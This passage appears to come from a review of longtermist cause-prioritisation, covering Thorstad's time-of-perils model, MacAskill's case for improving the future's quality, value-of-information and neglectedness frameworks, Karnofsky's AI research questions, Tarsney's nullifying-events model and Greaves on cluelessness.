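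Thorstad also tries assumptions that favour his opponents. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, the gain becomes fv/r, and if it grows with the square of the time, fv(2−r)/r². Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.5v or 4.5v if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and 50v or almost 50,000v if it is 0.2 per cent. Growth therefore mainly strengthens the case for reducing risk for people who are already optimistic about survival. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk by a tenth in *every* future century is worth five-ninths of a century when the risk starts at 20 per cent.

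### What a time of perils requires

The assumption that can restore a very large value, even to a pessimist, is that the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk stays at *r* for *N* centuries, including this one, and then drops for good to a lower level *q*. The gain from cutting this century's risk becomes

fv[1 − (1−r)^N] + fr(1−r)^(N−1) × v(1−q)/q.

The first part is never more than fv. The second is the extra chance of reaching safety multiplied by the value of a safe future, and it can be enormous. Thorstad calculates the gain from a 10 per cent cut when the perilous risk is 20 per cent per century:

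| Later risk per century | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

Without a time of perils, the gain would be 0.1v. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper, the hypothesis is that elevated risk will last fewer than 50 centuries and then fall below 1 per cent per century, but the table shows that barely meeting those limits adds almost nothing to the gain. For a pessimist, the gain is much larger only if the danger passes within a few centuries and the risk falls by a factor of roughly 100 or more.

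Thorstad examines three reasons to expect this and finds none sufficient. The first is that humanity will grow wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. To gauge how much that could achieve, Thorstad considers what would happen if the world's nations united and cared about everyone's survival instead of only their own citizens'. India and China each contain more than 15 per cent of the world's people, so uniting could make the danger at most about seven times as important to them.

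The second argument is economic. In a 2020 growth model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, as people grow richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose, so they move workers and research into safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments. However, the model assumes that danger comes from consumption, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. Safety research can also create dangers. For example, a system that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also send one towards it. The model also assumes that societies allocate resources optimally, although each country would prefer that others paid for safety.

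The third is settling space. This would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes but would hardly protect them against a hostile superintelligence, and MacAskill agrees. Ord estimates the existential risk from all natural causes over the coming century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth argument, that AI will end the danger, because the questions it raises are too difficult for a single paper. This omission is large for anyone who expects transformative AI this century. Evidence for the argument would have to show that AI systems could stop engineered pandemics and other attacks without becoming a permanent danger themselves, and that this protection could last for many thousands of years. Research on whether defence will beat attack in biology or computer security is therefore valuable partly because it helps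 settle how much survival is worth.

There is also a good reply to the model itself. The lowest later risk in the table is 0.01 per cent per century, but even that leaves less than one chance in 10⁴³ of lasting 100 million years. If the risk instead fell to one in ten million per century after two perilous centuries, a 10 per cent cut today would be worth about 160,000v. Someone who gave this scenario only a 1 per cent chance would still value the cut at 1,600v in expectation. One reader of the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* accepted that a constant risk after the perils would make the case for longtermism much weaker, though still fairly strong. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* has since extended the model to risks that vary in more complicated ways.

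This reply seems right, but it makes the argument depend again on small chances of enormous payoffs. Thorstad has shown that a high risk this century doesn't by itself make reducing it astronomically valuable, but not that the value is small. He also accepts that some work on existential risk may be worth paying for because it protects people alive today.

### Survival multiplied by quality

MacAskill's argument starts by approximating the expected value of the future as S × F (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025, *The basic case for better futures*). S, "Surviving", is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. F, "Flourishing", is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it, as a share of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

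MacAskill's example sets S at 80 per cent and F at 10 per cent, which are close to his own estimates, so the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Raising S to 100 per cent would increase this to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Raising F to 100 per cent would increase it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

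The arithmetic is correct, but the factor of 36 compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. A donor needs to know what the next million pounds would achieve. Because the model multiplies S by F, raising either by 1 per cent of its current value is worth the same. F's low starting point matters only if it makes proportional gains easier to obtain. It may, since F could double many times while S cannot double even once, but the figures don't show that it does.

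MacAskill also credits Trammell with a reason to think that the model overstates the value of preventing extinction. A world that needs rescuing from extinction is more likely than others to be badly coordinated or badly led, so its future will probably be worse than average. MacAskill then argues that improving the long-term quality of the future is more neglected than preventing extinction, because nearly everyone has selfish reasons to avoid a catastrophe. But he suspects that quality is harder to improve, so he claims only that the two kinds of work are of roughly similar priority.

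The advantage of improving the future's quality depends on F being low. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put F below 1 per cent. He later raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, then revised it to between 5 and 10 after further analysis. With S at 80 per cent, raising F from 1 to 10 per cent reduces the advantage of quality from 396-fold to 36-fold. If F were also 80 per cent, there would be no advantage. MacAskill concludes that better estimates of these numbers would be very valuable, which makes estimating them a research priority.

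### Whether a near-best future is a narrow target

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill defend the low estimate in two essays of the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025). They ask readers to imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, war has ended and animals suffer very little. Such a world could still contain a grave mistake its inhabitants didn't notice. It might treat digital beings as property, or give them votes and let them outnumber humans at every election. It might leave nearly all of space empty when filling it with good lives would have been far better.

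To show how one mistake could matter so much, Moorhouse and MacAskill treat the value of the future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth 1/2⁵, or about 0.03, while a nearly best future, at the 99.9th percentile, is worth 0.48. The average is thus about 6 per cent of a nearly best outcome, which is close to MacAskill's estimate of F. But the match means little, because they chose five factors as an illustration, and with two the average would be 0.25. The model also leaves out the possibility that people will notice a flaw and correct it.

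Moorhouse and MacAskill argue more generally that most moral theories are "fussy", meaning that very few futures come close to the best one. If value rises in proportion to the resources used well, an ideal society filling the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Some theories avoid this by limiting how good the future can be. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that many of these theories become fussy about harm instead. If a theory limits how much the good in a future can count and adds up the harm separately, then using one part in 10²² of a vast civilisation's resources badly could eliminate half of the achievable value.

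They conclude that only a narrow group of theories is an exception, and that those theories have serious problems. For example, they can imply that a tiny shift in the balance of good and bad across a million galaxies would turn a future no better than extinction into a near-utopia.

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value in a way that makes their conclusion harder to accept. They count a future as worth 10 per cent of the best one if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of the best future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. Anyone who puts F at 10 per cent must therefore rate an 11 per cent chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, above the future they expect humanity to have if it survives this century. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that such judgements aren't intuitively obvious, and add that preferring such a gamble needn't mean that anyone should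 take it. Someone who firmly rejects the judgement has a reason to doubt their theory of value, and with it most of the case for putting quality first.

### Whether people would find the target anyway

People can hit a narrow target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. Some readers of the drafts thought even a global dictator, given good enough conditions for reflection, would work out what is truly valuable and bring it about.

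Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt this. People now agree about health and wealth largely because both are useful for almost any purpose. Once everyone has plenty, a person who values only pleasure and a person who also values knowledge and friendship will want very different worlds. Advice from superintelligent AI would correct factual errors, but people could still ignore the moral advice or ask only for advice that assumes their own creed. Greater wealth may not make them altruistic either. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away around $50 billion a year, about 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn.

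They then consider whether there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are, the truth may be so strange that people who learn it don't want to act on it. If there are none, people who start from different values have little reason to end up with the same ones.

They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a small minority wants as many happy lives as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way while the minority takes the other galaxies, and each side would get nearly everything it wants. Trade works badly when both groups want all the resources for different purposes. It could also fail if one group extorts concessions by threatening to create what another group most hates. Carrying out such threats with even a small share of resources would ruin the result for anyone who thinks suffering counts for much more than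 happiness.

This part of the argument supports research on bargaining and preventing threats better than it supports any particular value of F. It is mostly speculation about beings much more intelligent than us, and MacAskill's own estimate rose about tenfold after he encountered some of these arguments.

### Significance, persistence and contingency

Even if the future will fall far short of the best possible, nobody can improve it unless some changes last. MacAskill treats the long-run effect of an event as the product of its significance, persistence and contingency. Significance is how much better or worse the resulting state of the world is while it lasts, and persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is how far that state depended on the event, or roughly the share of that time for which the world would not otherwise have been in that state.

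For example, Britain banned its slave trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its colonies in 1833, then pressed many other countries to follow. Abolition was immensely significant because slavery ruined millions of lives. It has lasted well so far, although Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union brought back forced labour on a vast scale.

Contingency is the hardest to judge. If the ban lasts 1,000 years but slavery would have ended a century later without the campaign, contingency is 10 per cent. The abolitionists then achieved a great deal by bringing freedom 100 years sooner, but they left the distant future unchanged. If slavery could have survived industrialisation, they may have changed the distant future too. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe the same uncertainty about liberal values in general, which may have spread because industrial economies favour them or because particular countries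 won particular wars. Historical research on which explanation is right would help to show whether campaigns to change values can have lasting effects.

A common objection to work on improving the quality of the future is that its effects will fade, while extinction is permanent. MacAskill replies that extinction is less different than it looks, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe. Taking both chances as a half, there is a 75 per cent chance that somebody replaces us. If the replacements would do as well as we would, preventing extinction is worth a quarter of what it would be if nobody could replace us.

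An AI takeover raises a sharper problem for the objection. MacAskill counts it as a failure to survive, but the AI systems would probably build a civilisation of their own. Anyone who says that preventing a takeover improves the distant future must therefore judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than ours, and so can't consistently refuse to compare two futures that humans control.

MacAskill also expects future changes to last longer than past ones. Rulers have always died and been succeeded by people with other ideas, but AI systems could keep enforcing a constitution indefinitely. Once people had discovered nearly every technology, new inventions would no longer upset the established order. He estimates, as a self-described personal judgement, that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future will be, mostly through changes other than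 extinction or AI takeover.

Survival has astronomical value only if civilisation becomes stable enough to keep extinction risk extremely low for a very long time, and that stability might also preserve its values and institutions. A person who expects a short time of perils followed by lasting safety should therefore find it easier than most to believe that improvements in quality could last too. In Thorstad's model with a constant risk of 20 per cent per century, making every century from this one onwards 10 per cent better is worth 0.4v, four times as much as cutting this century's risk by a tenth. If the improvement lasts only one century, it is worth 0.08v, slightly less than the cut in risk.

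The Effective Altruism Forum held a week of discussion about the series in April 2026. MacAskill's *Supplement* (2026), the version of the argument posted there, still gave improving the future's quality only comparable priority to ensuring survival. MacAskill regards the difficulty of improving quality as the strongest objection to his view, and he recommends at least finding out how difficult it is. He would start with space governance, the rights of digital beings, concentrations of power, and ways to give AI systems good values of their own as well as make them accept correction.

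## How to judge the value of answering a research question

Space governance, which MacAskill would study early, may affect most of the resources that humanity ever uses, but a thesis on it could still be worthless. Its author might try to design the ideal constitution for a society a million years from now, which nobody can yet do. She might propose a sensible treaty two years after governments had signed a bad one. Or she might show that an existing treaty was slightly better than diplomats had thought, which would not change their decision to keep it.

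An important subject is therefore not enough. Somebody must also be able to answer the question in time to improve a decision that matters.

### The value of information

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with new evidence rather than without it. MacAskill gives the example of someone with a 60 per cent chance of making the right decision about how to spend her resources. The right decision is worth 1 unit and the wrong one nothing. If new evidence would raise her chance to 80 per cent, its value is

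(0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) − (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0) = 0.2,

so she should give up as much as a fifth of the stake to get it. The evidence may sometimes mislead her, as long as she decides better on average.

Answering a research question improves a decision only if the answer changes what the decision-maker chooses. Suppose she is choosing between two programmes, A and B, and is 60 per cent confident that A is better. A study has a two-in-three chance of making her 80 per cent confident in A, which she would have chosen anyway, and a one-in-three chance of making her 80 per cent confident in B. In the second case, switching to B raises her chance of being right from 20 to 80 per cent. Since that happens a third of the time, the study raises her chance of being right by an average of 20 percentage points. If the study could only move her confidence in A to 55 or 65 per cent, it would be worth nothing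 for this decision, however good its methods, because she would choose A either way.

MacAskill uses the same calculation for handing resources to somebody else. If your best option is worth 1, and a successor is equally likely to find one worth 2 or one worth 0.5, passing the resources on is better, because its expected value is 1.25. Anyone judging a research question therefore has to compare answering it now with waiting, and with leaving it to later AI systems.

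His example assumes that the evidence arrives and that the person acts on it. A research project may fail on both counts, so its expected value is roughly

stake × rise in the chance of the right choice × chance of an answer in time × chance that someone acts on it.

The two questions below are invented, as are all their figures. Assume that each would take one researcher three years.

| | How should states divide the resources of other solar systems? | Which of two tests better catches dangerous orders for synthetic DNA? |
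|---|---|---|
| Stake | 1,000 | 10 |
| Chance of the right choice, before and after | 50%, 90% | 60%, 80% |
| Chance of an answer in time | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that someone acts on it | 5% | 40% |
| Expected value | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The question about space has 100 times as much at stake but half the expected value. If the chance that states would act on the answer were 25 per cent instead of 5, its value would be 1.0 and the order would reverse. Nobody could confidently tell those two chances apart, so the calculation is more useful for spotting a factor close to zero than for ranking questions that all look reasonable.

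A funder can raise the last factor by announcing which questions it would use answers to. Open Philanthropy's *Technical and philosophical questions that might affect our grantmaking* lists such questions, including how to compare a dollar spent on criminal justice reform with a dollar spent on farm animals or on the risks of advanced AI.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

To compare whole problems, effective altruists usually consider three factors. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the problem, tractability is how much of it extra effort would solve, and neglectedness is how little effort it receives already. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, which calls the first two scale and solvability, defines them as ratios so that they multiply:

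(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / extra person) = good done / extra person.

Suppose that solving each 1 per cent of a problem would save 10,000 lives, and that 1 per cent more effort would solve 0.1 per cent of it. If 50 people work on the problem, adding one more person increases the effort by 2 per cent, so the newcomer saves 10,000 × 0.1 × 2 = 2,000 lives. If 5,000 people already work on it, the newcomer saves only 20 lives.

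All three factors matter. Ageing causes almost two-thirds of the world's ill health, and only a few institutes study how to prevent its underlying causes, but many scientists think this is very hard to do. 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times as much, and adds the scores. Its staff consider two totals close even when they differ by three points, about a thirtyfold difference. They are reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, or a hundredfold.

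For a research question, importance is the value of having the answer in time, allowing for the chance that nobody uses it. Tractability is how much the chance of finding the answer would rise with extra work. *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* distinguishes inventing something from scaling up something that exists. An inventor should look at the total size of the problem, whereas a charity handing out cash should look at how poor each recipient is. Research is closer to invention, because everyone who faces the same decision can use the same answer.

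### Returns to research

Research usually has diminishing returns, because people take the best opportunities first. But it is often hard to tell how much work a problem still needs. A government that wants to give every child a laptop can estimate the cost fairly well, whereas nobody knows even roughly how much work an economical fusion reactor would take.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a model for such cases in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. Each problem has a fixed difficulty, the amount of work that solves it completely, and any smaller amount achieves nothing. We are very uncertain about the difficulty if no tenfold range, such as 10 to 100 years of one person's work, has more than about a 30 per cent chance of containing it. Cotton-Barratt suggests spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale between the lowest plausible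 difficulty, *x*, and the highest, *y*. The chance of success by the time people have done an amount of work *z* is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Suppose a question might take anywhere from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years to answer, and each doubling of the total work done adds about 7.5 percentage points to the chance of an answer, whether the total goes from 20 to 40 researcher-years or from 20,000 to 40,000. After 100 researcher-years without success, the next one has about a 1 in 690 chance of finding the answer. After 1,000, the chance is about 1 in 4,600.

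The model is deliberately crude. It assumes that the problem has a solution and that success could come at any moment within the range. The second assumption is unrealistic for fusion, where spending another $100 today won't produce a working reactor today.

Whole fields also seem to have roughly logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt points out that the number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly linearly while research spending has grown exponentially, as we would expect if returns were logarithmic. He expects very young fields to do better, and cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler which found that the number of first-rate contributors rose with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Under the square-root rule, quadrupling the number of contributors doubles the number of first-rate ones. Many longtermist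 questions belong to young fields, so assuming logarithmic returns may lead us to undervalue the next few researchers.

Even a correct answer may add less than it seems to. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt notes that people will probably solve most solvable problems eventually, so extra work mainly brings the solution forward. He therefore compares what would happen with and without the extra work. If a cure comes five years sooner, five years' worth of patients benefit. If an answer informs a one-time decision, getting it five years sooner has its full value only if people decide within those five years, and otherwise has none.

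Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will start to transform the world, so it is also uncertain when decisions about it will have to be made. Diminishing returns are a reason to give extra weight to early deadlines, according to a 2015 technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute, because people will have done less work on a problem by then and each extra unit of work will do more. If researchers will have spent 100 years of work on a question by 2030 and 1,000 by 2045, Cotton-Barratt's model makes an extra year of work ten times as likely to matter for a decision in 2030 as for one in 2045. It could therefore be reasonable to plan for 2030 even if 2045 seemed several times more likely.

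### Where the three factors mislead

A careless scorer can penalise a crowded problem twice, once because thousands of people work on it and again because they have already done the easy parts. 80,000 Hours adopted its precise definitions partly to prevent this. It measures solvability as the fraction of the remaining problem that doubling the effort would solve, so the size of the existing effort counts only under neglectedness.

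The three factors multiply to the right answer by definition. But *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that returns are logarithmic only if importance and tractability stay constant as total resources grow. They may change if, for example, the first ten researchers develop a method that makes the rest of the work easy.

Neglectedness also depends on where people draw the boundaries of a problem. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health, and 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person could exploit this. This is particularly easy in research, where a student can add qualifications to a question until nobody has asked it, which makes it look completely neglected.

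Counting the people who work directly on a problem can miss most of the relevant effort. Much of the progress against ageing probably comes from biomedical scientists studying something else. Similarly, a labour economist who has never heard of transformative AI may be answering part of a question about it. The opposite mistake is also possible. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* emphasises that a crowded problem may have a promising solution that nobody is pursuing.

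*Against neglectedness* argues more broadly that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when the reasons for it are bad. Longtermists can point to a plausible bad reason, since markets and governments give little weight to people who don't exist yet. But scholars may also avoid a question because they have tried it and made no progress. A direct estimate of what another year of work would achieve is better than the three factors, which are mainly useful when nobody can make one.

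### Karnofsky's list of questions

In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022) looked for questions whose answers would change what funders, companies and governments do. His eleven questions cover alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), strategy (which outcomes to aim for and how to reach them) and takeoff (the period in which AI goes from modest uses to transforming the world).

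| Heading | Question | What an answer could change |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | How hard is alignment? | Whether to campaign for caution or speed up the most responsible developers |
| Alignment | Which experiments would show how hard it is? | Which experiments to pay for, or ask forecasters about |
| Alignment | Which well-defined projects would help most? | Where to direct grants and new researchers |
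| Alignment | What result would deserve a $1 billion prize? | Whether to offer one, and for what |
| Strategy | How do the possible long-run outcomes compare in value? | Which dangers to accept in order to avoid others |
| Strategy | Who should develop transformative AI first, and how soon? | Whether to speed up or slow down AI in particular places |
| Strategy | What would a realistic good transition look like? | What companies and governments could agree to aim for |
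| Strategy | What should a developer do when it gets close? | What to prepare now, such as protection against theft |
| Takeoff | Which early uses of AI will matter most? | Which industries to learn about or work in |
| Takeoff | Will takeoff be fast or slow? | Whether to focus on AI developers or on institutions generally |
| Takeoff | How should longtermist funders invest? | How they manage tens of billions of dollars |

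Finding out how hard alignment is could be very valuable to funders. Helping responsible developers get ahead may intensify the race between companies, while campaigning for caution may slow the responsible ones most. A funder who doesn't know how hard alignment is can't tell which risk is worse, and might do harm with either grant. The stakes are clearest for the investment question, where Karnofsky estimates that one extra percentage point of return a year could easily be worth more than $1 billion over ten years.

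The list is weaker on whether anyone can find the answers. Karnofsky considers most of the questions extremely hard to investigate productively. In *Appendix 1*, he suggests ways to start on each. To find an informative experiment on alignment, for example, he would write down a naive one, explain in detail what is wrong with it, and try to write a better one. On who should develop transformative AI first, researchers at Open Philanthropy had built a spreadsheet that modelled each country's chance of a decisive lead and what might follow. They used it to look for conclusions that held under many different assumptions, and Karnofsky thought people would rightly mock anyone who relied on it for an important decision.

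Karnofsky also proposes a way for people to find out whether they can do this work without committing much time at first. After some background reading, they should set aside a day and see whether they manage two hours of solid progress. If so, they should try to do about 60 hours over four weeks, and then perhaps spend several months on a draft. He expects most people to stop early. When a reader asked whether researchers first need experience inside governments or AI companies, he replied that some exposure is important but several years aren't necessary. Such exposure can affect whether anyone uses the results, since an outsider may recommend something that no official has the power to do.

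In February 2022, Karnofsky estimated that organisations employed fewer than 20 people in total to work full-time on questions like these, not counting people working alone. For several of the questions, he knew of fewer than ten people doing relevant work. He had also seen no plausible proposal for what a company should do when it gets close to transformative AI. That August, a grant-maker commented that he had met many people who supported such work but few who had put substantial effort into it.

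Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since 2022. The Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute have closed and Forethought has opened, so the 2022 figure is a poor guide to the present. The difficulty of the questions could explain much of their neglect in 2022, so the figure didn't show that people were neglecting them for bad reasons. Karnofsky also expected the difficulty of alignment to become clearer anyway as AI advanced, so much of the value of studying that difficulty came from understanding it sooner.

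### Known questions or crucial considerations

Some effective altruists think the most creative researchers should look for questions nobody has asked. They hope to find a crucial consideration, an idea that would overturn one's priorities. The possible size of the future might be such a consideration for a donor who has always given to local hospitals. Bostrom is the best-known advocate of looking for these ideas, and 80,000 Hours recommends his *Crucial considerations and wise philanthropy*.

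A small chance of finding an undiscovered crucial consideration might have a higher value of information than a good chance of answering one of Karnofsky's questions. A better DNA test improves one decision, but a crucial consideration could mean that longtermists are wasting most of their effort, or even doing harm.

Karnofsky suspects that people have already found the easy ideas. Bostrom published his paper on the cost of delayed technology in 2003, eight years before effective altruism had a name. As far as Karnofsky could tell, nobody had found anything comparable in more than a decade, although the people behind the earlier ideas were still around. That is some evidence for his suspicion, but in Cotton-Barratt's model the chance of success falls with the amount of unsuccessful work, not the number of years. If as few people were doing this kind of thinking as Karnofsky believed, a decade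 without a discovery doesn't show that little is left to find.

He also argues that a new consideration would probably not displace AI as a priority. If the greatest problem turned out to be the suffering of electrons, a wise civilisation with well-controlled AI would be much better placed to deal with it. He compares this to a life-threatening situation, where escaping is probably the right goal whatever you learn later. The comparison works for problems that can wait, but less well for an idea that changes what counts as escaping, for instance by showing that a popular way of making AI safer makes things worse. People would need to know that before the transition to advanced AI.

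Karnofsky's third argument is that work on known questions may turn up new considerations anyway. For example, a week after he posted his list, a reader commented that it should include the question of how good the future will be if alignment succeeds. If the answer is "amazing", longtermists can concentrate on alignment. If not, they should put a large share of their resources into institutions and cooperation. A similar question later led MacAskill to treat the quality of the future as about as high a priority as survival.

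Karnofsky admits that the search for crucial considerations might be the most valuable work. For most researchers, his questions still look like the better choice, because each comes with a first step and a decision it could change. But diminishing returns are also a reason not to send everyone to the same list, and 80,000 Hours advises large groups to spread out over several areas. The first few people who look for crucial considerations may contribute a great deal even if the hundredth does not. One possible crucial consideration that philosophers already discuss is cluelessness, the possibility that we have no reasoned way to tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad on balance. If we are clueless in this sense, nobody can say which choice is right, and the value of information about the far future has no clear meaning.

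## Whether research can predict and steer the distant future

Suppose a funder can pay for either a study of space treaties or a trial of a malaria vaccine. The size of the future favours the treaty study only if there is reason to expect the study to make the future better. Many critics of longtermism doubt that there is. If they are right, the number of people who may live later doesn't strengthen the case for the study, because it multiplies an expected difference that is close to zero or could be either positive or negative.

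In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney distinguishes the worry that people can't predict their effects on the far future from the claim that they have no power over it, which he finds implausible. He argues that someone who knew the chance of every outcome of every action could write a book of instructions for the world's leaders, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to follow it. Ordinary people have the same power but lack the knowledge to use it this way. This is mildly encouraging for researchers, since they produce knowledge, though nobody expects them to produce as much as this person would have.

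The objection has three versions. The effects of an action may fade long before the distant future. They may last, but in ways nobody can foresee. Or people may never have thought of the possibilities that matter most.

### Effects that fade

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Buying vitamin A supplements would save about 333 lives at $3,000 each, or roughly 10,000 years of healthy life. The other option is to reduce existential risk, for which he counts only the benefits that come more than 1,000 years from now.

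To estimate those benefits, Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next millennium by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else. A million-dollar grant buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two trillionths of that total effort. If every hour helps equally, the grant raises the chance of survival by 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is 1 in 50 trillion. Tarsney thinks this figure is almost certainly far too low, but he wants assumptions that make longtermism hard to defend.

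Later events can cancel the benefit. A war in the year 9000 might destroy the civilisation that the grant saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species might have evolved and taken its place. After either event, it no longer matters whether anyone made the grant. Tarsney calls these exogenous nullifying events and assumes that they happen at a constant yearly rate, *r*. The chance that none has happened after *t* years is then e^(−rt).

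If people never settle other stars and civilisation goes on producing six billion years of healthy life annually, the grant is worth roughly

(2 × 10⁻¹⁴) × (6 × 10⁹) / r = 0.00012 / r

years of healthy life. That exceeds 10,000 only if *r* is below 0.000000012, or about one nullifying event every 80 million years. Tarsney considers this extremely demanding, because new intelligent species might evolve on Earth more often than that.

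The condition is much easier to meet if people settle space. Tarsney supposes that they begin to spread in the year 3022 at a tenth of the speed of light, and that the average star supports 300 million people. The volume they occupy then grows with the cube of time. Under these assumptions, the grant does more good than the vitamins if *r* is below 0.000135, or about one event every 7,400 years. The table gives the grant's expected value as a multiple of the vitamins' value.

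| Yearly rate of nullifying events | Earth only | With space settlement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.012 | 47 million |

The comparison therefore depends mostly on *r*, which nobody knows. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20 per cent per century, as in Thorstad's pessimistic example, *r* would be at least 0.0022 and the vitamins would easily be the better option. But Tarsney sees no clear reason to rule out a civilisation so stable that *r* is practically zero.

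He argues that this uncertainty strengthens the case for longtermism. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that people will settle space, and, if they do, one chance in 1,000 that *r* will be one in a million or less. The last figure in the table, multiplied by one in a million, is 47. The grant then does at least 47 times as much expected good as the vitamins, although nearly all of that good comes from a scenario that will almost certainly never happen. Tarsney suggests that the advantage of a typical longtermist project could well depend on a combined probability of something like 10⁻¹⁸ or less. With more optimistic assumptions about what the grant achieves and how likely settlement is, the figure might be 10⁻⁸ or more, though he warns against taking either number too literally. He concludes that the case for longtermism holds if one maximises expected value, but that people who distrust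 tiny probabilities still have reason to worry.

The model also bears on which longtermist projects to study. Tarsney suspects that *r* is higher for reforms of institutions and values than for survival, because later generations can undo a reform, or achieve it themselves if we fail to. MacAskill expects AI to make such changes last much longer. A tenfold fall in *r* can multiply a project's value by 10,000, so evidence about how long reforms last would probably be more useful to a funder than a better estimate of how many stars people can reach.

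Tarsney assumes throughout that the grant makes survival more likely rather than less. The next version of the objection challenges that assumption.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that most of our morally important actions have enormous consequences that we can't know, because they affect who will be born. *The Cluelessness Objection* gives the example of a doctor who, many centuries ago, saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. Lenman was arguing against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”*, the argument is that a consequentialist can hardly tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust, since its effects on later births are just as unknowable. We can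 obviously tell that Hitler did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, accepts most of what Lenman says about causes. Helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. A few seconds are enough to change which child they conceive, and therefore everything that child and its descendants do. Greaves also rejects the idea that all these effects cancel out. The total of many independent gains and losses tends to move further from zero as their number grows. So nobody can be much more than 50 per cent confident that helping the old lady leads to a better history.

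But people have to choose by expected value, and Greaves thinks the problem disappears when they do. Helping the old lady might lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but it is just as plausible that not helping her would. The two possibilities deserve equal probability, so they cancel out, and the benefit to the old lady decides the comparison. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

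Lenman rejects the reasoning because it relies on the principle of indifference, under which people give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no evidence favouring any of them. The unrestricted principle leads to contradictions. If you know nothing about a book's colour, the principle seems to give the book a 50 per cent chance of being red, because it is either red or not, but also a much smaller chance, because red is only one of many colours. Greaves replies that some restricted version must be right, since doctors rely on similar reasoning when they interpret medical trials. The reply seems good enough for the example of the old lady, where the two stories match in every detail.

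Complex cluelessness is harder. There is good evidence that insecticide-treated bednets prevent children from dying of malaria. But saving those children also affects the size of the population for decades, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Foreign charities might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide health care. In such cases, we have some reasons to think the unforeseen effects of giving are better than those of not giving, other reasons to think they are worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. The arguments about overpopulation and underpopulation are not symmetrical, so we have no reason to treat them as equally strong.

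Greaves explores the idea that a person in this position should use a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Suppose, with invented figures, that the direct benefit of the nets is worth 1 and that their effect on population is worth either +3 or −3. If *q* is the probability that the effect is good, the expected value of the nets is

1 + 3q − 3(1 − q) = 6q − 2.

A donor who considers every value of *q* from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable gets answers from −0.2 to 2.2, so she can't say whether the nets do more good than harm. A liberal rule lets her give or not, because neither choice is better for every value of *q*. A strict rule forbids any choice that another beats for even one value, so it rules out both giving and not giving. Greaves also takes seriously the sceptical reply that the donor should settle on one number and act on it.

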